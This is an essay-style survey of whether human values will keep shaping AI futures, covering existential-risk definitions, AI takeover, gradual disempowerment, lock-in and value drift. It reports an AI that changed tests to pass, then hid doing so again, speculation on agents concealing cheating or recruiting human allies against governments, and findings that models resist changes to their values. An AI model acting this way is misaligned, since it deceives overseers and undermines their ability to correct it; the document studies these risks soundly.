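# Preserving Human Values as a Test of AI Futures, and the Risk of Losing Them

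## What it would mean to preserve or lose human values

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change the world so much that people need a standard for telling a good future from a bad one. A common standard is whether human values still shape that future. In ordinary speech, human values are the things people care about and think worth having, such as happiness, friendship, knowledge, beauty, fairness and freedom. The preservation criterion is that an AI future is acceptable only if a preferred set of human values continues to shape it.

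Human survival is a simpler standard than the preservation of human values. For most disasters, the two standards lead to the same judgment, because a war or plague that killed everyone would also end nearly everything people care about. Advanced AI could lead to a future that meets one standard but not the other, as two imagined futures illustrate.

In one possible future, AI systems take control of the Earth and keep five million humans in a reserve. The humans are healthy, they have children, and their population stays steady for a very long time. They have no say over anything outside the reserve, where the AI systems use the planet, and later other planets, for purposes that no human would think worth pursuing. In another possible future, humans slowly stop having children, though nobody forces them to. After a few centuries no humans are alive, but the minds they built carry on. These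 minds love music, argue about justice, look after one another and regard the human past as their own family history.

Someone who counts survivors would rank the reserve far above the world of musical machines, but someone who asks what became of the things people cared about may well reverse that order. An impartial standard, which gives no extra weight to a being or a value for being ours, also lends some support to the world of musical machines. Greaves (2023) argued in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that replacing *Homo sapiens* with artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the two properties that make humans morally special, intelligence and sentience. Her condition does not require the successors to share human values. Intelligent and happy beings with no interest in music or justice would meet it but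 might still fail the preservation criterion.

### Attitudes and the goods they are about

The word "values" can mean people's attitudes or the goods those attitudes are about. A woman has honesty among her values in the first sense if she approves of it, tries to be honest and minds when others lie. In the second sense, honesty itself is a value, as are friendship and knowledge.

Human attitudes and human goods can each survive without the other. The people in the reserve may keep every attitude that people have today, still longing for freedom and admiring achievement, while having little freedom or achievement themselves. For the reverse case, Greaves mentions a takeover by AI that has no feelings but creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. Suppose that humanity is extinct by then, and that the new beings are happy but indifferent to everything else people cared about. Happiness,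 one human good, would then be abundant, but most human attitudes would have vanished.

Writers on the subject move between the two senses. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described one class of disaster as the disappearance of "the things we value", which are goods. His main instance was the erosion of "our core values", which reads more naturally as a remark about attitudes. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the relation between the two senses clearer. He wrote that before humanity settles its long-term course, it should aim to have more intelligence and sounder judgement, better global coordination, more technology and resources, and uncorrupted values and preferences. The last condition matters, he wrote, because it makes humanity more likely to want to realise human values. On this account, attitudes move people to bring about the goods.

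That is also why the preservation criterion is about values that *shape* the future. Values shape a future when what people care about helps cause what happens in it. If a distant alien civilisation discovered music independently, the universe would contain a good that humans prize, but human values would have had no part in it. Similarly, when Greaves measures the value of humanity's future, she counts only what would vanish if humanity went painlessly extinct at once, which excludes the pleasures of aliens whom humanity never meets.

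### Existential catastrophe and lost potential

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. The second half of this definition covers the reserve and goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper.

Bostrom began with a grid that sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable, and an existential risk is global and terminal. "Terminal" describes risks that kill people or that irreversibly take away most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to, as a lifetime prison sentence or permanent enslavement would. The five million people in the reserve fit the second description, at least if they aspire to more than the reserve can offer. Bostrom therefore defines an existential risk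 as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the grid sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and relegates violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. Bostrom did say that an endurable risk may still be a horror for those it strikes, and that the annihilation of a people is terminal for that people. But the objection has some force where values are concerned, because when a people disappears, its language, rites and way of bringing up children may be lost for good, even if humanity's total potential is almost unchanged. Some human values have presumably vanished this way already. Anyone who speaks of preserving "human values" therefore has to say which ones, and whether losing some of them counts.

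Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem someone gave it. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, his term for a civilisation with capacities far beyond present human ones. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only an extremely narrow range of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation evolves gradually and irrevocably towards a state where the things people value have vanished or barely exist.

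Bangs are the only class in which intelligent life must end early. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he assigned a substantial probability to shrieks and a significant one to the whimper in which values erode. His shrieks include a world that reflects the preferences of a single "upload" (a human mind running on a computer) that has outgrown all the others and stops them from doing the same. Another is a world whose goals come from the owners or designers of the first superintelligence. In both cases, the values of some human or humans may shape the whole future. Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

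The whimper needs more explanation, because nobody intends it and it happens at no particular moment. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve far faster than humans do. The most productive activities in such a world might not be the ones that people value, and agents who spent part of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" would then fall behind those who spent nothing on them. Play evolved in humans and other primates, presumably because it was useful, but nothing guarantees that the useful activities of the future will seem worthwhile to people, or even involve any consciousness. According to Bostrom, if property rights were almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists could keep what they had while their share of the whole shrank. Without that security they would probably die out. He thought the only remedy might be a singleton, a single decision-making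 body at the highest level, that could change the terms of competition to favour the hobbyists again. He presented this as a suggestive narrative, not a proof, and every step is open to dispute. It is still useful as a definition of one kind of loss, in which human values cease to matter although nobody attacked them.

In 2013 Bostrom replaced these classes with four others. Human extinction is the end of humanity before it reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so that only a small part of the possible value can follow and the flaw cannot feasibly be fixed. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but then permanently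 loses them. Flawed realization includes the older worry about competition among digital minds, as a case in which maturity begins well but is bound to deteriorate.

"Humanity" in this scheme means Earth-originating intelligent life, which would seem to include AI systems that people built. If so, a takeover that killed every human being and left a thriving machine civilisation would not, on a strict reading, be human extinction. It would count as a catastrophe only if the machine civilisation were itself a flawed realization. Bostrom's example of a flawed realization is a world where machines without conscious experience have replaced biological minds. That future would be rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to benefit from it.

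This makes the concept partly evaluative, as Bostrom acknowledged. An observer can establish extinction or stagnation without deciding what is good, but recognising flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a value judgement. Existential catastrophes are also not all bad by definition, since Bostrom counted every premature human extinction as one while allowing that some may be relatively benign on some theories of value.

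The size of the loss depends on what the future could otherwise hold. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. Five million people in a reserve over the same period would amount to about 5 × 10^13 lives of a hundred years each, or 0.5% of that number. The reserve would therefore be among the great disasters even if we counted only lives, as long as we included future ones. This count leaves out whose purposes govern the rest of the planet.

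The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which leaves humanity "locked into a bad set of futures" (*The Precipice*, 2020). He distinguishes three kinds by what becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation is intact but has little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). The reserve is an unrecoverable dystopia if one looks at the whole system that contains it.

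"Potential" is ambiguous, though, and Greaves tests three readings of it. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. She rejects this reading with the example of a global dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The dictatorship looks like a catastrophe, yet it barely changes the best possible future, since people might still escape. The second reading is the expected value if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This excludes the scenarios that worry people, because a lasting dictatorship is a case in which nobody expects humanity to act for the best. The third is plain expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. On this reading, definitions that mention potential are equivalent to definitions that mention expected value.

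Her argument implies that "permanently" should mean that recovery has become very unlikely for as long as the future lasts. If the word meant that reversal was impossible, no outcome would qualify, since some freak event could always undo it.

All these definitions leave unclear what counts as valuable. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a paper on definitions by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a commenter complained that a definition based on loss of expected value only shifts the problem to the word "value", which is opaque. The complaint is fair, because two people can agree on every fact about the world of musical machines and still disagree about whether a catastrophe has occurred.

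### Value extermination and its neighbours

Value extermination is the outcome in which the values people hold, or a favoured set of them, permanently stop shaping the future. The term is not standard, and most writers discuss the outcome under broader headings, such as flawed realization or dystopia, that also cover other kinds of loss. A separate name is useful because this outcome can occur whether or not humans survive.

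| | Human values shape the future | Human values do not shape the future |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans survive** | People live on, and what they care about steers events, whether they make the decisions themselves or AI systems act faithfully for them. | Value extermination without extinction: people live on, as in the reserve, while the world runs on other goals. |
| **Humans do not survive** | Extinction without value extermination: successor minds carry on what people cared about. | Extinction and value extermination together: no intelligent life remains, or AI systems remain and pursue goals of their own. |

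The lower row of the table covers extinction, and the right-hand column covers value extermination. In the cell where they overlap, an AI system kills everyone and fills the world with something worthless. People usually have this scenario in mind when they worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Something is also lost in two other cells, the reserve and the succession, and counting survivors misjudges both.

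Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone dies. It often accompanies value extermination, as in the reserve, but can happen without it. An AI government could permanently refuse to take instructions and still run the world according to what people care about, because it had a lasting concern for them. People would lose their power but their values would keep their influence, so this case belongs in the upper left-hand cell. Some people would object that self-government is itself one of their values.

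Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time and can no longer be revised. Whether it amounts to value extermination depends on which values are fixed. If AI systems fixed goals of their own, human values would lose their influence. If a small group of people used a superintelligence to fix their own values, some human values would shape the future indefinitely, but nearly everyone else's would not. The definition includes the words "or a favoured set of them" to cover this second case. A liberal democrat looking at a permanent theocracy would easily recognise human values in it, but would still say that the values that mattered had been lost.

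Value drift occurs when the values of a person, a society or an AI system change over time without anyone having chosen the overall change. It could take a civilisation from preserving human values to losing them without any single event marking the loss. Whether a civilisation that has drifted has lost human values is often a matter of judgement, since its members' values descend from present human ones by many small steps.

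Real cases would also fit the table less neatly than its cells suggest. The people in the reserve may lay out their gardens and raise their children according to their own values, so those values do shape a tiny part of the future. Bostrom's hobbyists with secure property would hold a shrinking share of everything. The definition concerns the future at large, and influence over a millionth of it is close enough to none for most purposes, but there is no sharp cutoff.

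Value extermination and existential catastrophe can also each happen without the other. Suppose that a war destroys civilisation for good, and that the survivors farm, marry, worship and tell stories on a ruined planet until the sun becomes too hot. That would be permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, but human values would still shape everything that was left. Now suppose that AI successors have wonderful lives that owe nothing to human ideals. Human values would no longer shape the future, but by Greaves's impartial reckoning this need not be a catastrophe.

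A definition in terms of influence has one practical advantage over a definition in terms of value. Choosing a set of values requires judgement, but once someone has specified the set, whether those values still shape events is a factual question. However hard it is to answer, people who disagree about what is good can work on it together.

### Five versions of the criterion

People who say that human values must continue may mean at least five different things by it.

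The most literal proposal is to keep today's values as they are. It is definite, because researchers could in principle survey what people care about now and check later whether it still counts. It also defers to living people rather than to some improved version of them. But suppose someone had permanently fixed the values of 1500. Much of the world then accepted slavery, and European courts burned heretics with the approval of serious and devout people. Those people would have said that the policy preserved everything that mattered. Hardly anyone alive today would agree, and unless moral progress is already complete, people in 2500 would have a similar complaint about a policy that fixed today's values.

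Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. He argues that even if everyone agreed on a wish, humanity would face a serious existential risk of choosing a future that looked best at the time but was in fact dismally flawed. Preserving only a few abstract values, such as kindness and truth, would help somewhat, but it would leave open what those values mean in practice. People in 1500 also professed them, yet some of those who burned heretics believed they were saving souls. Much of what has changed since then is therefore the understanding of what kindness requires.

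A second proposal is to preserve what people would endorse on reflection, if they knew more, reasoned better and had longer to think. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed target for AI systems, is a well-known version. This proposal handles the case of 1500 better, because people of that time might have come to reject slavery by their own standards. It is harder to accept when reflection leads to a result that living people dislike. For example, an AI system might correctly work out that after full reflection people would no longer love their own children more than anyone else's, and rearrange the world accordingly next year. Nothing of value would be lost by the standard of reflective endorsement, but most parents would say that one of the central human values had disappeared.

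The obvious reply is that people, on reflection, would object to having the conclusion imposed on them before they had reached it. That may be true, but then it matters that people actually do the reflecting, and a correct forecast of their conclusions is no substitute. Reflection may also lead people to different conclusions, depending on the convictions they start from and the order in which they meet the arguments.

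One could therefore preserve the process of revising values and leave its results open. Bostrom's 2013 paper comes close to this view. It argues that if humanity is deeply uncertain about its ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, its ability to recognise value and steer by it. A society that could still change its mind would not be stuck with the values of one era, as it would be if those of 1500 had become permanent. A long series of individually acceptable changes is a hard case for this proposal. Suppose each generation has technology that can alter desires as well as satisfy them, and makes a modest alteration after an open debate. By the fiftieth generation, nobody has a sense of humour, close friends or any curiosity, and nobody misses them. The first generation would have been appalled by this result, even though the process of revision never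 broke down.

A supporter can either accept the fiftieth generation as the legitimate heir of the first or limit where the process may go, which means protecting some particular values after all. Bostrom's wording has the same problem. He asks that values not be corrupted and, if possible, be improved, but telling corruption from improvement requires some standard besides the consent of the people whose values are changing.

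A fourth proposal is to keep humans as the ones who do the valuing, rather than to preserve the content of their values. Bostrom quotes a passage by the philosopher Robert Adams that could support it. Adams thinks of the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes particular cultural traditions and people's hopes for their grandchildren. He holds that continuity matters to this project as it does to a person's own life. On such a view, it is not enough for someone in the future to care about justice if that continuity is lost.

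The proposal seems too permissive in one case and too strict in another. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* describes people whose rulers have bred and conditioned them to be content with their place. These people are human and they value things, above all comfort and company, so the proposal counts their world as acceptable. But in 2002 Bostrom listed the same world as a well-known scenario of the crunch type. The musical machines fail the proposal's test, however much they love what people loved. Bostrom's later paper considers descendants who have changed too much to interbreed with present humans. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species tracks what people have reason to value, and adds that a permanent bar on such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe. One can widen "human" to include every descendant, built or born. But if the machines qualify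 as descendants because they love music and justice, the test again depends on the content of their values.

The last proposal is to keep humans in control. It rules out the reserve, and people can monitor in practice who is able to stop or redirect whom. By itself it does not secure much else. Huxley's world has human controllers, and so does the shriek in which the owners of the first superintelligence choose its goals. Control by all of humanity could also go badly. Humans could be in charge throughout Bostrom's example of a small population that lives in misery amid a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities that it does not use. He expects general agreement that this would be a dismal failure if nobody reversed it.

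Suppose an AI system understands people well and gives them health, friendship, art and difficult things to attempt, but never asks for their approval. They are content, but they decide nothing. Whether they have lost a human value along with control depends on why control matters. If people value deciding their own future for its own sake, these people lack something good, however pleasant their lives are. If control is only a means of securing other goods, they have lost a safeguard against a disaster that did not happen. That safeguard is very valuable while people cannot yet tell a trustworthy AI system from an untrustworthy one, or a wise choice of values from a foolish one, because those who keep the power to change course can correct a mistake. This argument supports human control during a period of uncertainty much better than it supports permanent human control.

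## How human values could lose their hold on the future

Human values could stop shaping the future in at least four ways. Misaligned AI systems could take control, or competition could push people out of the work that now gives them influence. A small group could use AI to impose its own values permanently, or culture could drift until few of today's values remained. Humans could survive any of these. One can also lead to another. For example, a group that seizes power with AI it does not fully control may soon lose that power to the AI.

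### Takeover by misaligned AI

In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, on the danger of an AI takeover. He used "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, whether an audience member or Donald Trump, would have as little success as one person trying to stop the US military.

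For an AI takeover to succeed, AI systems must become far more capable than people, and their training must leave them with goals nobody intended. They must then act on those goals, defeat human opposition, and keep the power they gain.

Christiano thinks the capability may arrive soon, because companies want AI to do the research that improves AI, and each improvement would speed up the next. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), his evidence included a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems now do around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the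 evidence for such a feedback loop weak. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), he put its probability at 10 to 20% over three years, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If Erdil is right, people will probably have more time to prepare, though the rest of the argument is unaffected.

The unintended goals could come from reinforcement learning, a common training method in which developers give a system a task, score the result and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A high score does not always mean that the system did what the developers wanted. A coding system scored on whether its program passes a set of tests, for example, can change the tests instead of solving the problem. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told the magazine Persuasion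 about users who caught an AI doing this. He said it admitted the mistake, then changed the tests again and hid what it had done. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said in Toronto that agents penalised for cheating may conceal it better instead of stopping, and that a system could begin to treat the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles.

In this argument, an AI "wants" an outcome, or has it as a "goal," if it reliably chooses actions that lead to it. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it reliably chooses moves that lead to a win, even though it has no feelings about winning.

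The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that today's language models could not want power. Living things have goals of their own because they must keep feeding and repairing themselves or die, and natural selection has removed those that did it badly. Language models generate text for people and take their goals from a user's prompt, so in his view they have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. He also rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, because he thinks a mind without a humanlike sense of what is relevant would have to search more possibilities than any physical computer could handle.

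Heylighen's account is theoretical, and it fits a chatbot answering a question better than an agent that works for days towards a score. A goal that someone else gives an agent can also cause trouble. An agent told to get the best possible test result has a reason to steal the examiner's password, even if it is indifferent to its own survival. Heylighen too treats reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its scoring, as a real problem.

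In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that an AI system in a fight with humans could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government tried to shut the system down, an ordinary person might not know whether AI was causing the crisis or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI.

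In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts much of this but lists several points where events could turn out better. A system that cheated its way to a reward might not care about controlling anything else. It might judge a wider attack too risky, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage. He suspects that many people's main doubt is whether a contained incident could grow into the loss of a whole company and then of the world.

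Human values could also lose their influence in a world that no single ruler controls. Palladium's 2023 essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that no agent or system of values can stay unified enough to determine the whole future, because minds and political bodies always contain divisions and fall into conflict once external resistance is gone. It predicts an endless struggle among new forms of artificial life, in a future perhaps "incompatible with natural humanity".

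How likely all this is remains a matter of judgement. In September 2026, according to Infobae, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. That remark is loose enough to fit the earlier figure, since 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He said that he had no quantitative model and that any number was a subjective opinion.

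### Whether people would survive it

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that humans would probably survive a successful AI takeover, though many people assume it would kill everyone, because keeping humans alive would take so few resources. He estimates that current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that a surviving human population could live on a small fraction of that.

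A rough calculation with energy gives a similar number. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10^13 watts, and the sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, which is 20 trillion times as much. AI systems that had spread through the solar system could therefore keep humanity supplied with a tiny share of the energy available to them.

On this view, AI systems would not need to kill everyone to gain power, and hunting down the last survivors would be a waste. So humans would survive if a small fraction of the AI systems cared about them even slightly. Even without kindness, AI systems might keep promises they had made to win human helpers, want people for scientific experiments, or feel something like nostalgia. If AI disempowers humanity, MacAskill puts the probability that the human species lasts beyond 2100 above 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more.

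One objection is that AI systems that place no value on human life would not give up even one part in 10 trillion of their resources to preserve it. Both sides of this argument cite how people have treated monkeys. People cleared forests for farmland, mostly without any hatred of monkeys, and monkey numbers fell. Yet people also spend money on conserving monkeys, easily more than a billionth of the world's annual economic output, which is only about $100,000. A similarly small amount of concern from an AI might be enough to prevent human extinction. But people's concern did not prevent the deaths of a great many monkeys, and there is no guarantee that an AI would have even that much.

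The estimate also uses the resources of the entire solar system, most of which AI systems could reach only after a takeover. At the start they would need factories, power stations and mines on Earth, where people live. Sparing humans at that stage could mean building more slowly or in less convenient places, and could also mean leaving alive the only beings able to make a rival AI. People could die even if the AI systems had no wish to kill them, and Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many would die during the transition, or soon after it if humans could not maintain a habitable environment.

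Another difficulty is that humans may not be safe if only some AI systems care about them. A powerful faction that wanted humans gone would have to succeed only once, so the systems protecting them would have to stop every attempt. A faction that did care about humans might also have its own ideas about how they should live. People kept alive for an experiment, for example, might not live in a way they would choose.

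These considerations weaken MacAskill's argument but do not refute it. Once AI systems had access to the solar system, sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of their resources, so survival seems a serious possibility, with the greatest danger in the early years. But the survivors could end up much like the people in the reserve. Christiano says that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. A takeover would therefore fail the preservation criterion however many people survived it.

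### Gradual displacement by competition

People could also lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on humans. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and songs and political ideas spread only if people take them up. That dependence gives people some influence even where they have no vote or little legal protection.

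AI could remove the dependence gradually. For example, one company might have a human read every supply contract it negotiates, which takes a day, while a rival lets an AI system sign within a minute. The AI system would make occasional mistakes, but the rival would be cheaper and win most of the business, so the first company's directors would have good reason to copy it. Soon the AI systems would negotiate mainly with each other, and the contracts would become so long and change so quickly that no person could return to the job, even though no one had chosen to give up human control of trade.

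According to Kulveit and colleagues, losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in another. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to please citizens who no longer earn much. Some oil states are a partial comparison, since they can pay their police and soldiers without collecting much tax from the population. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying, and AI systems could write much of what voters read about proposed laws.

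Life might be comfortable for a long time, and MacAskill suspects that people would feel fairly content with their disempowerment in most scenarios. But their income would depend on institutions that no longer needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually be unable to get even basic necessities. Human values would lose influence before then, for the same reason that Bostrom's hobbyists are outcompeted. People might still care about leisure, beauty and fairness, but whatever made companies and states grow fastest would determine how society used its resources.

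This may already be starting in AI research. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow. People would then have to rely on AI to review other AI, and a human who signed off on the result would have formal authority but little idea of what to object to.

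Human values might lose their hold on the future even if AI has good intentions. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares an advanced AI that asks humans for feedback with a person who asks a dog whether the household should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before a walk, but it cannot understand the larger question, and even after the move it only partly understands what happened. A kind owner would still consider the dog's comfort, and some people would deliberately choose a similar arrangement for humanity, an idea called handover.

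The chain could break if AI systems reliably acted for the people they represented. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano described his typical picture of the future as continued economic and military competition among groups of humans, with AI systems doing more and more of the work. He was describing outcomes that seemed achievable or likely, not a disaster. If every AI investor and diplomat faithfully served a human client, people could stop working and still have their interests represented. AI advisers could also explain complicated decisions and warn people when they were losing influence.

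Even AIs that serve people faithfully cannot fully protect human values from competition. A client who tells an AI investor to put human welfare ahead of profit will lose money to clients who do not. Preventing this requires a rule that binds all of them, such as a tax, a treaty or a law that keeps certain decisions in human hands. People can make such rules most easily while governments still need people, so it matters a great deal whether the rules come before that need ends. Competition also erodes values only where it is present. A secure, rich country may be able to afford many inefficient things, as rich countries now afford orchestras and national parks.

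### Lock-in by a small group of people

In 2019, according to Palladium, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman justified limiting investors' returns by saying the company could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is the part of the universe that anything starting from Earth could ever reach. However seriously one takes the remark, it raises the question of what would happen if a few people controlled AI that powerful.

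Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A dictator depends on police who may refuse orders, clerks who may leak documents and generals who may back a rival. AI systems that could do all these jobs would make that cooperation unnecessary. They could also watch every citizen continuously, which no secret police force has had enough officers to do.

A dictator's death has ended or loosened many regimes. Advanced AI might extend a dictator's life, perhaps by copying his mind into a computer. Even without that, AI systems could keep enforcing his instructions after he died. That enforcement would turn a dictatorship into value lock-in, because a regime that outlives its founder normally passes to heirs who change their minds.

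Most people would probably survive rule by a small group of humans. Human goals usually involve other people, since rulers want subjects, admirers and families, whereas an AI might have no use for people. How the survivors lived would depend on what the ruling group valued. One group might let people run their own lives but forbid political change, while another might enforce a single religion down to the details of dress. In both cases a few people would settle, by their own values, questions that everyone else, including later generations, might have answered differently.

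Lock-in requires an AI that does what the group wants, which is technically hard to achieve. In presenting the interview with Christiano, Patel writes that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A conspiracy that relied on such an approach would therefore be about as likely to produce an AI takeover as a lasting human regime. Progress on alignment makes AI takeover less likely, but it can make lock-in easier unless people also settle who gives the AI its orders.

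Rivals could also interrupt a regime's efforts to secure its power. Christiano warns that security at leading AI companies is not strong enough to keep very powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, from leaking or being stolen. He considers this dangerous because a theft could start a race in which nobody could safely slow down, but a theft would also break a monopoly on the technology. New technologies have often upset the balance of power, and a regime might have to survive many of them before its position was secure.

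The Palladium essay would go further and say that any regime must eventually divide. Its evidence comes largely from human minds and politics, along with mathematical results that it says rule out rational self-unification in many circumstances. It is uncertain whether this evidence applies to a government of AI copies. Thousands of identical systems could inspect one another's records and replace any copy that had changed, which human courtiers cannot do. But the copies would still need to interpret their instructions in situations the founders never imagined, and copies with different experience might interpret them differently. A lock-in that lasted ten thousand years would not be strictly permanent, but it would still govern hundreds of generations.

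### Drift and the narrowing of culture

Human values can also change without anyone seizing power. In 2026 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people who fear value drift among AI systems should also fear it among humans, where it is as serious a problem.

He reconstructs the fear of AI as follows. One day AI systems will hold most of the power, and what happens to humans will depend on the middle of the range of AI values, weighted by each system's power. Today those values are friendly to humans. But a mind's values are spread across many of its parts, so they change when the parts change, and nobody can prove that they will not become murderous.

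Hanson then applies this reasoning to people. He says that what we admire in our neighbours comes mostly from culture and only in small part from DNA, and he gives the Aztecs as an example of how alien other humans' values can be. Values changed slowly in the past because almost everything did. But for the last century and a half, the world economy has doubled about every twenty years, and successive youth movements have greatly changed what people think is right. He argues that if this continues for a few more centuries, some generation of human descendants could come to want many other humans dead, through the same process that people fear in AI.

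AI could speed up drift in human values and also narrow the range of human cultures. If hundreds of millions of couples asked the same few AI systems to improve their wedding speeches, each speech might get better, but fewer would contain the odd phrases particular to one village or family. The effect would be deeper for school lessons, sermons and bedtime stories, because parents and communities use these to pass on what they care about. Language models learn from human writing, and if earlier models produce much of the new writing, their slight preferences could spread through the whole culture.

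Value drift does not itself kill anyone. People go on having values and acting on them, but over many generations those values may have less and less to do with ours. When a culture becomes less varied, there are also fewer places where people might notice a mistake. Practices that most people now reject, such as slavery, had opponents partly because a minority somewhere lived or thought differently. People could interrupt the drift by deliberately supporting that variety, or by insisting on AI systems that write in their own tradition. Drift can also reverse, as when young people revive customs that their parents abandoned.

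Critics of Hanson's comparison often argue that if AI systems could disempower humanity within a few years, changes that take human culture centuries hardly matter for the decision at hand. Hanson disputes the timing because he expects decades to pass before AI begins to dominate the economy. He adds that people whose real concern is speed should be equally afraid of human minds running on computers, which could also change fast. They could reply that they are, and Bostrom raised this kind of worry in his account of fast-evolving digital minds.

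A second reply is that human nature limits how far human values can drift. Such limits may exist, though Hanson is surely right that they are wide, since they have allowed human sacrifice. Heylighen describes how evolution has given animals internal signals that guide them towards survival, such as the bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry. Humans inherit many such signals, which probably help to explain why parents in very different cultures have loved their children. AI systems have learned about parental love from text but have not inherited it, so further training might more easily remove what they learned.

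Some of Hanson's critics also believe that human values have changed mainly because people reasoned their way towards moral truth. He answers that nobody can name arguments that both produced most of the recent changes and would have persuaded our ancestors. This is a fair challenge to a flattering view of history. Still, people can have good reasons for an attitude they first acquired from fashion, so how they acquired it doesn't settle whether they would keep it after reflection.

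Hanson says he worries less about hostility between ancestors and descendants because evolution strongly discourages it, but this applies to human families and has no obvious counterpart in AI. His argument therefore works better for the loss of values than for killing. Someone who wants present human values to last should worry about drift in values among humans as well as about AI, but one danger does not make the other smaller. Hanson's political conclusion is cautious. He opposes regulating AI mainly because he thinks the world's institutions are not good enough to do it well.

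### What the values of present AI systems look like

Part of the disagreement is about what AI systems are like now. Hanson claims that today's language models are more pro-social and law-abiding than most humans, and that they value humans more than most humans do. He offers no measurements and invites readers to ask their favourite model. Researchers have tried more systematic methods.

The AI company Anthropic studied its own model, Claude, in *Values in the Wild* (2025). It took 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week of February 2025 and removed those that involved little judgement, which left about 308,000. An AI system then identified the values Claude expressed in its answers, for example by stressing caution in medical advice, and found 3,307 distinct ones. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Claude strongly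 supported the values users expressed in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, typically when someone asked for something harmful. Anthropic also found a few cases of values such as dominance and amorality, which it attributed mainly to users who had tricked the model into abandoning its normal behaviour.

These results fit Hanson's impression, and the data come from real use. However, they describe a good professional manner, and a company should expect to find helpfulness in a product it trains to be helpful. The high rate of support for users' values could also reflect either respect for the user or a tendency to agree with whoever is asking.

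Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used a more artificial test in *Utility Engineering*. They had models choose repeatedly between pairs of described outcomes, then inferred from the choices how strongly each model preferred one outcome to another. More capable models chose more consistently, as if they had a single scale of value. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones, and it placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also more opposed to later changes in their values.

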